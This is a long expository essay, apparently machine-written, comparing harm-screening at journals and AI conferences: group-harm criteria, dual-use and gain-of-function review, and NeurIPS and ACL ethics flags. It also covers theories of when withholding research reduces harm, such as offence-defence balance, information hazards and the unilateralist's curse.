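# Editorial harm-screening at scientific journals and its lessons for publishing AI research

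## Three systems for screening papers for harm

Editorial harm-screening is a journal's or conference's check on whether publishing a paper could harm people, separate from its check on whether the paper is correct. In ordinary peer review, other specialists assess a manuscript's methods, evidence and importance before an editor decides whether to publish it. A paper can do well on all of these and still lead to harm through what readers do with it. It might describe an ethnic group in terms that feed discrimination, explain how to make a virus spread more easily, or present a face-recognition method that a government could use against protesters.

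Publishers and conference organisers have written such checks into their rules in three areas. Journals that publish research on human populations check for group harm, meaning harm such as stigma or discrimination to a population that a paper describes, including members who took no part in the study. Life science journals check for dual-use research, which scientists do for legitimate purposes but others could misuse to cause harm. AI conferences ask about a wider and less clearly defined set of consequences, from surveillance to carbon emissions.

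### Where institutional ethics review stops

Institutional ethics review protects the people who take part in a study. Before the study starts, a university or hospital board asks whether participants have consented, what injuries they risk and who will see their data. The board has usually finished its work before anyone writes the paper. Suppose a team reanalyses stored blood samples and reports that members of a small religious minority are more likely to carry a gene variant that earlier work linked to aggression. The board has little reason to object, because the donors consented and nobody can identify them. But the published claim can stigmatize the whole minority, nearly all of whom never gave blood. A machine-learning paper with no human participants may never go before a board.

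Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, distinguishes two kinds of harm in *Editorial Principles and Guidance*, its rules on content that may harm human groups. Some harms come directly from doing the research, such as injury to participants, needless suffering of animals or damage to heritage. Others come indirectly from publication, such as stigma against a vulnerable group or the use of results to justify policies that undermine human rights. Editors weigh the indirect harms "above and beyond any institutional ethics review", and an ethics board's approval does not bind them.

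The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, makes a similar split. Its main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) lists harms from the research process under one heading and consequences for society under another. Authors who work with human participants must follow their institution's review procedure. If there is no formal procedure, they may use an informal equivalent, such as review by colleagues. This exception matters in AI because many authors work at companies without a review board.

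### Papers about human groups

Springer Nature introduced its guidance in August 2022. It opens the document with the freedom to pursue lines of inquiry without fear of censorship, and counts new knowledge as a benefit even when the research has no obvious application. But it reserves the right to decide, on occasion, that harm outweighs that benefit.

Authors' first duties concern how they categorize people. Researchers who sort people by race, sex, religion, disability, social class or a similar attribute should describe how they did it, define each category as closely as the study allows, and justify the choice, including whether a funder imposed it. They should also explain whether and how they controlled for confounding variables, other factors such as income, nutrition or pollution that could produce the same difference between groups. Those who use race or ethnicity should report who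 supplied the terms and who assigned people to them, avoid using race as a stand-in for income, and, in biomedical work, keep genetic ancestry separate from race. Much of this is good research practice, and a reviewer with no interest in harm could ask for all of it, so it is hard to tell later whether a revision came from harm-screening or ordinary peer review.

Other duties concern consequences, and they require authors to think through the implications of their work for the groups they study, including inadvertent ones, and to put the findings in a context that makes misuse less likely. If a result could help someone undermine people's dignity or rights on the basis of sex, gender identity or sexual orientation, the article itself must show that the authors considered the risk and ways to reduce it.

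Editors then have four criteria for content that may need changing or refusing. In paraphrase:

- **I.** The content rests on the assumption that one human group is inherently superior or inferior to another, whether biologically, socially or culturally.
- **II.** The content undermines the rights and dignities of a person or group, or someone could reasonably perceive it as doing so.
- **III.** The text or images disparage a person or group, directly or indirectly.
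- **IV.** The submission speaks from a single privileged perspective, shuts out other voices, and presents that perspective as general.

Criterion II is the broadest, because an editor can apply it whenever a reasonable reader could see an affront to a group's rights or dignity, without finding that harm has occurred or is likely. Criterion I is narrower. It concerns a paper's premise, so a study that measures a difference between two groups does not fall under it merely by finding one. Springer Nature words the criteria differently in the part of the guidance on sex and gender. Criterion I there covers content "premised to draw harmful conclusions" about a population, which shifts the focus from a paper's assumptions to its conclusions. Criterion IV there covers work that overlooks the overlapping inequalities faced by women of colour and by LGBTQ+ people of colour.

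Editors have the same powers over research papers, reviews and opinion pieces. They may raise concerns with the authors, consult outside ethics experts or ask for changes, and in severe cases they may refuse the paper. After publication they may correct, amend or retract it. The guidance contains two tests that are not quite consistent. One allows editors to decline a paper when a substantial risk of harm outweighs any potential benefit, while the other, the four criteria, does not take benefit into account. Editors must therefore use their own judgement when a paper meets criterion II but would plainly improve medical care for the group in question.

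### Dual-use review in the life sciences

Dual-use review is older and grew out of physics. In the workshop proceedings *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (National Academies, 2025), the biosecurity scholar Gigi Gronvall traced it to the Cold War, when American officials worried that open publication was helping Soviet missile builders. A committee of the academies concluded in 1982 that the country was safer relying on open scientific achievement than on secrecy. In 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, left fundamental research either open or classified, "and nothing in between".

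Attention turned to biology after the anthrax letters of 2001. On 15 February 2003, a group of 32 journal editors released proposed standards at a scientific meeting in Denver, as Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research*. The standards appear in the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), whose signatories included the editors of *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The review article *Dual dual-use research of concern* summarises the statement's four points. First, papers must include enough detail for others to reproduce the work. Second, fear of abuse is legitimate, so editors should deal responsibly with safety and security issues in the manuscripts they receive. Third, journals should set up processes to review such manuscripts. Fourth, if an editor concludes that the potential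 harm of publication exceeds the potential benefit to society, "the paper should be modified, or not be published."

The first and last points are in tension, because the details that let a colleague repeat an experiment are often the ones that would help someone misuse the work. Modifying a paper is also hard to reconcile with the 1985 directive, which, according to *A New Approach*, rules out cutting sensitive passages unless officials invoke export controls. Editors who faced worrying virus papers almost always published them in full, often after asking the authors for more information about their safety precautions.

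Current publisher policy still uses the balancing test of 2003. Under Springer's *Dual Use Research of Concern*, if someone could directly misapply a manuscript's contents to threaten health, security, crops, animals or the environment, editors may publish it only if the benefit outweighs the risk. They may take expert advice and may send the manuscript to reviewers who assess only its potential for misuse. If the risk is greater, they decline it, though the publisher expects this to happen only very rarely. They may also correct, retract or remove a paper already published. Authors should disclose whether regulations subject their study to dual-use review and, if so, name the authority that approved it and give the reference number.

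That expectation reflects where the burden of proof lies. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* says that in dual-use debates, people take the benefits of research for granted but require someone to substantiate the risks. Criterion II of the guidance on human groups requires less proof, since a reasonable perception is enough for it to apply. The same publishing house issued both sets of rules, yet a doubtful case could fare quite differently under each.

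Journals' screening practice is less settled than their policies suggest. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the National Academies workshop that editors handle biosecurity cases one at a time and usually consult several experts about borderline ones. She added that journals "don't really have a good general solution."

#### What the US government asks, and what it used to ask

Funders and governments, like editors, sort life-science research by risk. Their main category for two decades has been dual-use research of concern, or DURC. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines DURC as life-science research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could misapply, with only minor modification or none, to pose a significant threat. The threat may be to public health,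 agriculture, animals, the environment, materiel or national security. The condition about modification narrows the category most, because nearly any work on infection could contribute to harm after years of further effort, while DURC includes only work that is close to usable as it stands.

The 2024 policy was meant to merge three earlier ones, from 2012, 2014 and 2017, into a single system of oversight by universities and funding agencies, running from the grant proposal to the end of the project. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Executive Order 14292 rescinded it the day before and gave officials 120 days to prepare a replacement, which took them more than fourteen months.

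The replacement is the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. It marks a move from lists of named pathogens and experiments to a judgement of risk, and from overseeing the most dangerous work to forbidding federal money for it. The central category is dangerous gain-of-function research. A project belongs there if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes with a biological agent:

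1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a host population more susceptible;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Second, the work must be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society. The definition explicitly includes information hazards, which are harms from the spread of knowledge itself, so a finding can count against a project even if no microbe leaves the laboratory.

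Research that only might meet this definition can still receive federal money after review. The investigator and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. A single national body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days when feasible. Unlike a board that protects participants, these reviewers consider people outside the study, and they do so at the funding stage, well before there is a manuscript. Institutions that break the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

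The US policy on high-risk life sciences research devotes one paragraph to journals. It says outlets "should consider" setting up procedures for potential gain-of-function manuscripts, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. Journals don't have to ask authors to identify such work in the cover letter, but if a journal advises it, authors must describe their precautions, any limits on information that came with the funding, and the status of their institution's review. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the health department's emergency arm, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), says the policy is not meant to impede publication of basic or applied research.

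The new US federal oversight policy no longer uses the category "dual-use research of concern", but Springer still asks authors whether regulations place their study in it. The policy's prohibition mostly doesn't cover purely computational biology, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The policy does cover plans to make the designed agents in a laboratory. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor the overlap of biology and AI.

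Much of the federal oversight system is not yet in place. Federal agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to institutions, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to appoint their committees. On 28 July, the National Institutes of Health said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that all research it had already paused would stay on hold until its own requirements were in place. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are broad enough to hinder the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The federal policy gives researchers a strong reason, unrelated to journals, to abandon virus projects in 2026.

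### Statements, checklists and flags at AI conferences

Researchers in machine learning publish mainly at conferences, where committees accept or reject thousands of papers on a fixed schedule. In 2020 NeurIPS became the first large conference to ask authors to address harm, requiring every paper to include an impact statement, a passage describing the possible social consequences of the work. *AI Ethics Statements* recounts that the organisers replaced the statement in 2021 with a checklist of yes, no or not-applicable questions that authors answer when they submit. The checklist includes a question about social consequences alongside others on reproducibility, data and research ethics.

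The checklist is still compulsory in 2026, but the NeurIPS handbook does not require a section on broader impacts. Authors should still consider negative effects, and they may discuss them anywhere in the paper within the page limit. A paragraph on misuse therefore takes a little space from experiments and proofs, which must fit in the same nine pages. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors who are frank about limitations and harms, and reminds them that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically no reason to reject a paper.

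A code of ethics underlies the checklist and covers eight areas of concern: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias. Most entries are requests that authors consider or communicate a risk, but a few are bans. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits the circulation of work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. Under the code, authors who release models with a high risk of misuse should include safeguards, such as making users accept a code of conduct before they get access. Anyone who reports a security hole in a system should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure.

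Screening itself starts with an ethics flag, which an ordinary reviewer or editor uses to send a paper to specialist ethics reviewers. At NeurIPS, either a reviewer or an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, can raise one. The NeurIPS (2026) call for volunteers describes what happens next. Each ethics reviewer takes up to five papers, mostly within a two-week window in July. Ethics reviewers advise the program committee on risks and propose mitigations that the authors can work into a revision. The authors see the comments without the reviewers' names and may reply. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, but if one is accepted, its authors may publish the ethics review.

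Ethics reviewers cannot reject papers. Only the program chairs can, and in extreme cases they may reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality. In past cases, they gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. A paper can also lose its status as a publication if someone discovers violations later.

The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main ones for research on language technology, share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Its flagging rules date from February 2024. Reviewers and action editors, who manage individual submissions, can flag a paper but must give a written reason. Ethics chairs make an initial assessment and then assign specialists. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) sets the threshold at a risk of harm greater than the field's current norms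 allow. This unusual standard spares reviewers from reassessing the ethics of the whole field with every paper, but it also lets harmful practices go unflagged once they become the norm.

Most of the guidelines concern what not to flag. Under them, reviewers should not flag a paper just because it lacks an ethics section, which is optional, or has an incomplete checklist. They also should not flag it just because it uses human annotators or a dataset on a sensitive subject such as misinformation, has an application in medicine or law, or is about ethics. Reviewers had been flagging papers for all these reasons, often leaving the justification field blank. Alikhani and Prabhakaran warn that too many flags could hold back valuable research.

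The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has also reorganised its rules, replacing its single *Publication Ethics* page with two documents, one on research ethics and one on the ethics of peer review.

AI conferences rarely control whether the public sees a paper. Authors may post a preprint, a public version without journal peer review, before or during submission, and NeurIPS does not penalize them for it. A program chair who rejects a paper for its potential harm can deny it prestige and an audience at the meeting, but the method may already have been online for months. The editors of 2003 had noticed that scientists also communicate through seminars and electronic posting, but these were secondary channels in biology at the time.

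### Five steps in common

The three systems use different terms but put a manuscript through much the same sequence. The author first states how the study categorised people, states whether dual-use regulations apply, or completes a checklist. If someone then flags the manuscript, specialists review it for harm, and editors, or program chairs at a conference, make the decision. A remedy follows, which may be as light as an added paragraph. Most papers leave the sequence after the author's declaration because nobody flags them.

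| System | Who triggers review | What harm counts | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers about human groups (Springer Nature) | Editors | Disparagement of a group, assumptions of inferiority, threats to its rights or dignity, including reasonably perceived ones | Changes to the text; refusal; correction or retraction |
| Dual-use review (life-science journals) | Authors by disclosure, or editors | Misuse that threatens health, agriculture, the environment or security | Modification; refusal; correction, retraction or removal |
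| AI conferences (NeurIPS, ACL Rolling Review) | Reviewers, area chairs or action editors | NeurIPS: eight areas from safety to bias. ACL: risk above the field's norms | NeurIPS: proposed mitigations; safeguards on release; rejection; loss of publication status |

Where the rules spell out the specialists' role, specialists only advise. The final decision stays with people whose main job is to pick good papers, and who may care more about losing an exciting result than about a diffuse risk to strangers. The rules also depend heavily on generalists to flag papers, because a specialist in biosecurity or discrimination law never sees a paper unless a generalist first notices something wrong with it.

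Editors have few options between publishing a paper in full and not publishing it at all. They can make acceptance conditional on specified changes. They can also redact the paper, leaving out some methods or data, and use managed access to share the missing parts only with vetted people. For high-consequence biology, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends agreed criteria for redaction, secure platforms with graded access, and a review before submission. These are still recommendations in 2026, which shows how few of these intermediate options journals have put in place.

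### Three outcomes, and what to compare them with

A screen can work as its designers hoped, do damage, or appear active while having no effect. Its rules alone are not evidence for any of these outcomes.

*Changed research* means that the screen led authors to alter what they studied, how they studied it or what they released. Adding a sentence about limitations counts as a weak change, and dropping a dangerous step from the methods or requiring people to apply for access to a model counts as a stronger one.

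A *chilling effect* occurs when researchers avoid a lawful and useful topic because they expect trouble. A screen is supposed to deter a biologist from an experiment that would arm a terrorist, but it has a chilling effect if she gives up a vaccine study because the forms look similar. An outsider who sees only that a paper is missing cannot easily tell which of these happened.

*Gaming* means satisfying or exploiting the rules while defeating their purpose. The most common form is probably surface compliance, in which authors formally meet a requirement without the reflection it was meant to prompt, for instance by pasting in the same paragraph each year. Authors can also take a refused paper to an outlet that doesn't screen for harm. Reviewers can game the system by raising a harm concern against a paper they dislike for other reasons.

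Claiming that a screen caused any of these outcomes requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Suppose a conference introduces a checklist and the share of its papers that discuss misuse rises from 10 to 30 per cent, while the share at a similar conference with no checklist rises from 10 to 25 per cent because newspapers have begun to write about misuse. The best estimate of the checklist's effect is the difference between the two increases, 5 percentage points. This estimate is sound only if the share would have risen equally at both conferences without the checklist. Many authors submit to both, and those who start discussing misuse because of the checklist may also do so in their papers for the other conference, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

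Chilling effects are harder to measure because journals have no record of studies that nobody started. Counts of published papers help only if analysts can separate the effect of screening from everything else that leads researchers to change topics. If fewer papers on altered viruses appear after 2025, the federal funding pause is a more likely cause than any journal's policy. It would be useful to compare researchers under the pause with others, perhaps abroad, who face the same journals but still have their funding.

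Gaming is hard to identify because a stock sentence about social effects is sometimes honest. A proof about an algorithm's convergence may have no foreseeable social effect worth a paragraph, so a stock sentence is honest there, but it is evasive in a paper on voice cloning. An analyst therefore has to compare similar papers and ask whether their authors would have thought about misuse without being required to. For papers that authors take elsewhere, the analyst has to find out whether the harmful details reached the public anyway, and how much later.

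Editors who withhold a paper as harmful are predicting that publishing it would cause harm. According to *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, few studies have examined whether such fears are justified, and some evidence suggests that people systematically overestimate the harmful outcomes of research and underestimate the helpful ones. The article proposes forecasting tournaments, in which scientists and editors predict the harm from controversial papers and researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. It also proposes testing retraction against milder responses, such as publishing the paper alongside critical commentaries. A screen that prevents some harm might still be a poor choice if a commentary would have prevented as much and kept the finding available.

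## Theory: when withholding a finding reduces harm

Withholding a dangerous result makes people safer only if it hampers those who would misuse it more than those who would guard against misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives AI researchers a framework for making that comparison when they decide what to publish. It extends to knowledge the idea of an offence-defence balance, which international relations scholars apply to weapons such as the machine gun. The paper defines an attacker as anyone who would use the knowledge to do harm on purpose, and a defender as anyone who would prevent or limit that harm.

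The framework covers only security. It leaves out economic growth, better medicine and other benefits of science, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

### What attackers gain

Attackers gain nothing from a paper whose contents they would have had anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession, and it depends on whether attackers could work the result out themselves or get it from one another. The estimate has to cover all likely attackers, many of whom have far less talent and money than the most capable ones, such as a government laboratory. Secrecy can therefore still reduce harm even if the most capable attackers would get the result anyway.

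To use a finding, attackers must also notice the paper, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, such as equipment or practical skill. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, describe how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme in 2001 after reading Western biomedical publications. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory and began growing the bacterium, but never carried out the large-scale release it had planned.

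Publishing a finding most helps people who are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the Goldilocks zone. Among these people, a new insight in an AI paper helps strong researchers who would otherwise have narrowly missed it, code helps weaker programmers, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford the computing power to train their own.

The number and skill of likely misusers matter too. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) points out that if there are only a few and they are sophisticated, an easily found result can be shared widely with little added risk, because they probably know it already. But if there are many unskilled ones, most of them may never work out even an easy result on their own.

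### What defenders gain

Publishing a finding helps defenders only if it tells them something they did not know and could not easily have found out. A warning is redundant, for example, when a technology has one obvious misuse. Someone also has to work on a fix, an effective fix has to be possible, and it has to reach the people at risk.

How long attackers can exploit a weakness depends heavily on how quickly it can be fixed. Suppose attackers would find a weakness on their own in a year, and a fix would reach everyone a month after defenders learn of it. Publishing today would give attackers a month to exploit the weakness, while privately warning defenders would allow the fix to reach everyone before attackers found it. If the fix took five years instead, publishing would give attackers five years and a private warning would give them four. Telling no one can be worse than either, because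 work on the fix may not start until attacks begin.

### Why software, pathogens and AI come out differently

Software is the favourable case for disclosure. Flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well have found a given one already. A patch often takes only weeks to write, fixes the flaw completely and installs automatically over the internet. Researchers therefore tend to warn the software's maker first and publish later.

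Physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy he knew was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand. He came from computer security, where publishing a flaw is normal, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Publishing research on a pathogen may favour defence if scientists can develop a treatment in reasonable time, but for some viruses, including HIV, they have tried for decades to develop a vaccine without success. Publishing nuclear engineering research favours attack even more, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps people make a bomb but doesn't help them build a shelter.

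Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to defend against than software because AI often exploits social habits. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognize one another by voice, and no update can replace that habit. Software that detects fake voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and wrongly flagging real speakers. Detectors can also help attackers. When researchers tested Grover, a 2019 model that writes fake news articles, they discarded the articles their detector caught and found that the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on them.

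They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. They base this on argument and examples, not on a count of attacks.

Their warning against copying another field's norms came out of the 2019 debate over OpenAI's staged release of its text generator GPT-2. Both sides borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", while a critic objected that software researchers usually wait only about a month. But a month is reasonable for software because patches take weeks. We can infer little from that about how long readers, platforms and schools need to adapt to machine-written text.

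### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) calls the wider problem an information hazard, which it defines as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes harm from false information.

He separates several ways in which information can be dangerous, and they call for different editorial remedies. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, which an editor can redact. An idea hazard comes from a general possibility, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Redacting details does little there, because a capable reader can work them out. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a potent option among many public ones. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, add the product hazard, which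 is ready-made software that people can use for harm even with little skill or motive.

Trying to suppress a finding can itself create an attention hazard. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Attackers can learn which approaches experts fear from a public quarrel over whether to print a paper, and Lewis and colleagues report that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda's own programme. An editor who intends to refuse a paper therefore has reason to do it early and quietly, though outsiders cannot check a quiet refusal.

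Judging papers one at a time also has a weakness, because two harmless papers may be dangerous in combination, and a field may become dangerous through steps that each seem too small to justify stopping. Shevlane and Dafoe advise assessing the family of methods a paper is likely to lead to. This is sensible advice for a funder, but an editor who followed it would have to reject an author's paper because of what others may do later.

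### When the least cautious decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how a harmful finding can be published even when everyone who knows it means well. Suppose several scientists know a dangerous result, all want what is best for the world, and any of them can publish it. Each estimates the value of publishing with some error, and the most optimistic estimate determines whether the result is published. If each has a probability p of wrongly judging publication beneficial, the chance that at least one of N will publish is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the paper's model, if publishing is harmful by one standard deviation of the estimation error, a lone scientist wrongly publishes about 16 per cent of the time, but with five scientists the chance that at least one publishes is about 58 per cent.

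Journals are in the same position when an author can resubmit. Suppose each of five journals independently refuses a hazardous paper with probability 0.8. All five refuse it with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so an author who is willing to try all five gets it published about two times in three. To keep out nine in ten such papers, each journal would have to refuse about 98 per cent of them.

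Refusals are unlikely to be independent, because journals have similar policies and may consult the same few experts. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance that none publishes would rise to 0.8. But a harmless paper wrongly refused by one journal would then be refused by all of them. The table adds a harmless paper that each journal would wrongly refuse with probability 0.1, and a third arrangement in which the five vote independently and all must follow the majority.

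| How the five journals decide | Hazardous paper stays unpublished | Harmless paper stays unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, one after another | 33% | 0.001% |
| Always the same verdict | 80% | 10% |
| Binding majority vote | 94% | 0.9% |

A vote among journals works well because it prevents one journal's excessive optimism or pessimism from deciding the outcome. But rival journals would have to show one another confidential manuscripts and accept being outvoted.

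A milder measure is to tell the next journal about an earlier refusal. If that raised each later journal's chance of refusing from 0.8 to 0.95, all five would refuse about 65 per cent of the time. But editors who learn only that two colleagues refused a paper, and not why, could repeat their mistake. Bostrom describes a similar case, in which drivers on their way to a festival reach a vandalised signpost, each with a two-thirds chance of remembering the right turn. Once two cars have gone the same way, everyone behind follows, and one time in nine they all get lost.

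Journals cannot keep a result secret by refusing it if the author can also post a preprint. A server that does not screen for harm will never refuse a paper as harmful, so the probability that every outlet refuses it is zero. If there is no preprint, journals can at least delay a paper, which has some value if defenders use the time.

The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse when every reviewer can veto a paper, because the decision then depends on the most cautious person instead of the least cautious. If five reviewers each had a 0.1 chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paper, and judged it independently, they would block it 41 per cent of the time.

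Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their reasoning, demand a wider margin of benefit before acting alone, or defer to a group or institution. They suggest that the journals' screening agreement of 2003 may have helped in this way. They also raise the objection that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most contemporaries would have stopped. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. They think scientists today are less deferential, so the curse is a bigger danger now. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, builds on the point about mavericks.

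Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should ignore the argument that someone else will publish anyway, and choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. This is right for a field setting its norms, since otherwise everyone could use the same excuse. It is less convincing for a single editor, who cannot control what other journals publish. If she rejects a paper that a rival journal will publish next month, she loses the chance to accept it on the condition that the most dangerous details are removed.

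### Group harm, where there may be no attacker

A paper that stigmatizes a population can do harm through its readers, without anyone building or breaking anything. An employer may become warier of applicants from that population, or a legislator may find support for a policy. Three of Bostrom's categories fit this kind of harm well. True information can mislead people who combine it with false beliefs (an ideological hazard), strengthen a bias they already have (a biasing hazard), or disrupt the shared expectations that sustain a good social norm (a norm hazard).

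Parts of the offence-defence framework still apply. Counterfactual possession matters, although a prejudiced reader usually holds the belief already and the paper gives it scientific authority. Using the result takes almost no skill, so the Goldilocks zone extends to anyone who can read a headline. A rebuttal can serve as a fix, but like Shevlane and Dafoe's social remedies, it spreads slowly and doesn't reach everyone.

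The division into attackers and defenders fits papers about populations less well. If a paper correctly finds that an inherited disease is more common in a minority, an insurer may raise premiums because of it while a health service offers free tests. Some people will do harm without meaning to. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework could extend to unintended harm, with careless users in place of attackers, and note that researchers can then fix the technology before release. The equivalent for a paper about a population is to revise it, making the kind of changes that Springer Nature's guidance already asks for.

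Withholding is also a weaker remedy for papers about groups of people. Managed access makes sense for a virus sequence because vetted laboratories can use it while others are denied access. It works less well for a paper about a group, because the harm usually comes from the conclusion, which fits in a sentence. Withholding the paper can also harm the group if it leaves a rumour unanswered or a medical need unrecorded. Bostrom notes that when the danger lies in partial information, the best response may be to provide more. The framework therefore supports revising such papers more often than rejecting them. The exception is a paper that does little except lend respectability to a claim its evidence cannot support, which ordinary peer review should already stop.

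### The case for openness

Open publication lets outsiders find mistakes, including mistakes about how dangerous something is. In 2013 researchers reported a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence for safety. Lewis and colleagues recount that when other laboratories received the bacterial strain, their tests contradicted the claim about antitoxins and the claim about how much the sequence differed from those of known toxins. Because the sequence was secret, fewer people could check the danger or work on a treatment. But the laboratories that corrected the claims had received the strain directly, so sharing with qualified groups might have been enough, provided that it happened quickly and someone chose the groups well.

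Publishing a finding also reaches people who could help defend against its misuse but whom nobody would have thought to contact. The benefit depends on whether a defence exists and who would build it. If the main defenders are large technology companies with many AI researchers, they may be the most likely to discover the result independently, and so learn little from publication. A small clinic or newspaper is less likely to discover it independently and would learn more.

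The argument from trust concerns power, because people who control secrets gain status from them. Bostrom observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Withholding AI research could leave control of the technology with a few rich companies and countries. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) weighs this danger against the risk of misuse. It proposes that established procedures and institutions decide what to withhold, so that a laboratory cannot use safety as a pretext for keeping its advances to itself. AI research mostly lacked such institutions at the time.

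Bostrom's best argument for near-absolute openness is that norms of truth-seeking are fragile and convenient exceptions could wear them away, which is itself an information hazard. A journal can limit this risk by stating its grounds for refusal narrowly and in advance, but it cannot remove the risk, since each exception becomes a precedent for the next.

### Between full release and silence

Much of the disagreement softens once there are more than two options. Ovadya and Whittlestone sort them by content, timing and distribution:

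- **Content.** Researchers can release a system that anyone can run, the source code, the training data, a weaker trained model, or only a paper, with more or less detail.
- **Timing.** They can release at once, on a fixed later date, in stages of increasing power, or after an event such as someone else's replication. They can also hold the work back and reassess it every few months.
- **Distribution.** They can release to everyone, to people who apply and pass a check, or to a trusted community with a shared repository.

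Whittlestone and Ovadya add that AI researchers already choose among these options for practical and commercial reasons, and that few always publish everything needed for a straightforward replication. Access tends to widen and is hard to take back, which is a reason to start with a narrower release when the risk is uncertain. Editors control only some of these options. They can ask for changes to content and sometimes delay a paper, but controlled distribution needs somebody to vet applicants and run the repository for years.

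The RAND proposal of October 2025 sets out a procedure for such choices. Investigators answer ten questions when they propose a project and another sixteen within eight weeks of its start, then repeat the exercise before publication. They score the likelihood of misuse and its consequences from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the two averages into one of four recommendations: publish normally, publish without the hazardous methods or data, share the results only with people who need them, or do not do the research. For example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 give a recommendation to publish without the hazardous methods or data. Managers then weigh the recommendation against the expected benefits.

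Like the US policy of July 2026, the proposal starts its assessment before the work begins. This is its main advantage over a journal's check, because a team can still change an experiment it has not done. But the scores are rough. Atanda and colleagues caution that the grid puts a 0.01 per cent chance of disaster in the same band as a 1 per cent chance, although the second carries a hundred times the expected harm. Investigators may also answer "I don't know" to questions about preventing or detecting misuse, even though the defenders' half of the comparison depends on that information. Every decision also stays inside the research centre, even when its managers call in an independent panel, so the arrangement does little to address the worry about insiders judging their own secrets.

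## Records kept by editors and conference organisers

Organisers of AI conferences have published counts of the papers they flagged, changed and refused for ethical reasons, while journal editors have mostly described their decisions in general terms. Comparing the conference counts requires care, because organisers changed their procedures from year to year and sometimes counted different things under the same name.

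### NeurIPS and ICLR

NeurIPS began ethics reviews in 2020 with one adviser and a pool of 22 specialists. They assessed only papers that ordinary reviewers had both flagged and rated highly on technical grounds. Thirteen of that year's 9,467 submissions met both conditions; the submission total comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The organisers said they rejected four of the thirteen on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally, in a statement quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity.

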